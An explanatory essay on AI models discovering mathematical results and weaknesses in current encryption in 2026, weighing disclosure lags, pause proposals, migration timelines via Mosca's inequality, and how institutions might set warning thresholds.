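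The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research. People trust encryption because it has survived attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI would lose from a pause, so none of them is neutral and the argument has to be judged on its merits.

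The case for a pause depends on whether rivals would find the weaknesses themselves or would have to steal them. Events in 2026 mostly favour Goldwasser, since the two companies found weaknesses separately and also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But both are American companies with models of similar strength. A rival with weaker models might need much longer, and in that case a pause would buy time. It would also leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first. If the NSA's request was as Digg describes it, a small team with restricted access could keep looking for weaknesses under either plan, and the dispute would be only over the team's size and who supervises it.

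Announcing a danger without details also had a drawback. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts had to explain that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, while still advising businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but that re-evaluating its projections was urgent.

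To judge how far to trust an encryption method, cryptographers need to know about AI's failed attempts to break it as well as the successful ones. The CIRG panel asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. An encryption method that survived a large, documented effort deserves more trust than one that no company has tested, and without this information nobody can tell the two apart.

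### How much warning do institutions need?

The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the timing problem with a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

The secrecy period matters because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Matishak and Martin report that in June, President Trump ordered organisations to protect their most important systems by 2030, or 2031 for digital signatures, and gave government agencies until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several years, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

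The table assumes that data must stay secret for ten years. It uses two hazard rates from conjectures, 0.01 a year historically and 0.09 a year in late 2026, to show how much the forecast matters.

| Replacement finished | Old encryption must hold until | Chance of a break by then, rate 0.01 | Rate 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2037 | 10% | 61% |
| End of 2030 | End of 2040 | 13% | 72% |
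| End of 2035 | End of 2045 | 17% | 82% |

Neither rate was measured on encryption. The higher one may be too high, because a practical break requires more than a theorem, but 0.01 looks too low now that two companies have found weaknesses. The answer depends far more on the rate than on the deadline. Switching early is still worthwhile, because messages sent after the switch no longer depend on the old encryption.

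An institution also shouldn't wait to switch until a break is likely. If a break would cost 20 times as much as switching early, a 5 percent chance of one is enough to justify the switch. Forecasts decades too late, like many of those for the Riemann hypothesis, could put the estimated chance below even 5 percent.

### Why public evidence lags

| Result in 2026 | Known inside the company | Public | Lag |
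|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 16 November | 20 November | 4 days |
| Lattice results | 16 November or earlier | 30 November | At least 14 days |
| Weaknesses in current encryption | Summer | 2 December, without details | About 10 to 23 weeks |

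Companies published harmless theorems within days but withheld dangerous findings for months. They had good reasons, but this means the public waits longest for the news that most affects its safety. The lag in the table also doesn't include the wait for access to the models themselves. Xiaolei Wu, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F. OpenAI's October results included the answer, which came from a model Wu could not use. Wu had expected such a result about a year later.

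Public evidence was still useful. On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, the family of methods that includes RSA. The official warning came 12 weeks later.

Companies could shorten the lag by disclosing internal results sooner. They already share some of these results with the government. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of the cooperation but likens it to "a secret regulatory regime". Officials had months to prepare that banks and hospitals didn't get, and outsiders can't judge whether the government's decisions were sound.

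Most theorems are of no use to an attacker. When one is, the objection to telling everyone is that the news alone can help attackers, just as a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Wilton wants OpenAI to reveal how it chose its problems and how often it failed, and the main reasons to refuse are commercial. Auffinger recalls that biologists changed their habits during the Human Genome Project, when the Bermuda Principles called for the rapid release of sequence data. A later agreement made funding agencies partly responsible for keeping data open and crediting those who produced it. AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar rule for them would probably have to come from governments or large customers.

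Fixed lists of test problems would show progress without revealing methods, provided that testers could run them on internal models. The second round of First Proof used models that were public on 28 May. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the test was behind the state of the art from the start. Outside testers could bring a sealed list to the company and publish only the score. But companies may train their models for such tests, and a list becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Tao describes good open problems as a resource that AI is mining in a "non-renewable fashion". For encryption, a test on real systems would create the knowledge that people fear, so testers would need deliberately weakened versions that nobody relies on.

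A company can commit in advance to act when its models reach a stated threshold, as Anthropic's policy does for models that speed up AI research. This reduces the temptation to explain away bad news. But it can also lead to disputes about measurement when a result falls close to the threshold, and if the company does its own measuring, outsiders have to trust it. A government could assign the measurement to independent evaluators, but they would need access to confidential data, and the public would have to trust the evaluators instead.

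Which warning sign an institution watches for matters as much as who measures it. A threshold such as "AI solves a Millennium problem" is easy to verify, but it would have been crossed only on 5 September, when the companies were probably already talking to the NSA about encryption. An institution that needs four years to respond should choose an earlier sign, such as success against weakened encryption, and accept that it will sometimes prepare for a break that doesn't happen.
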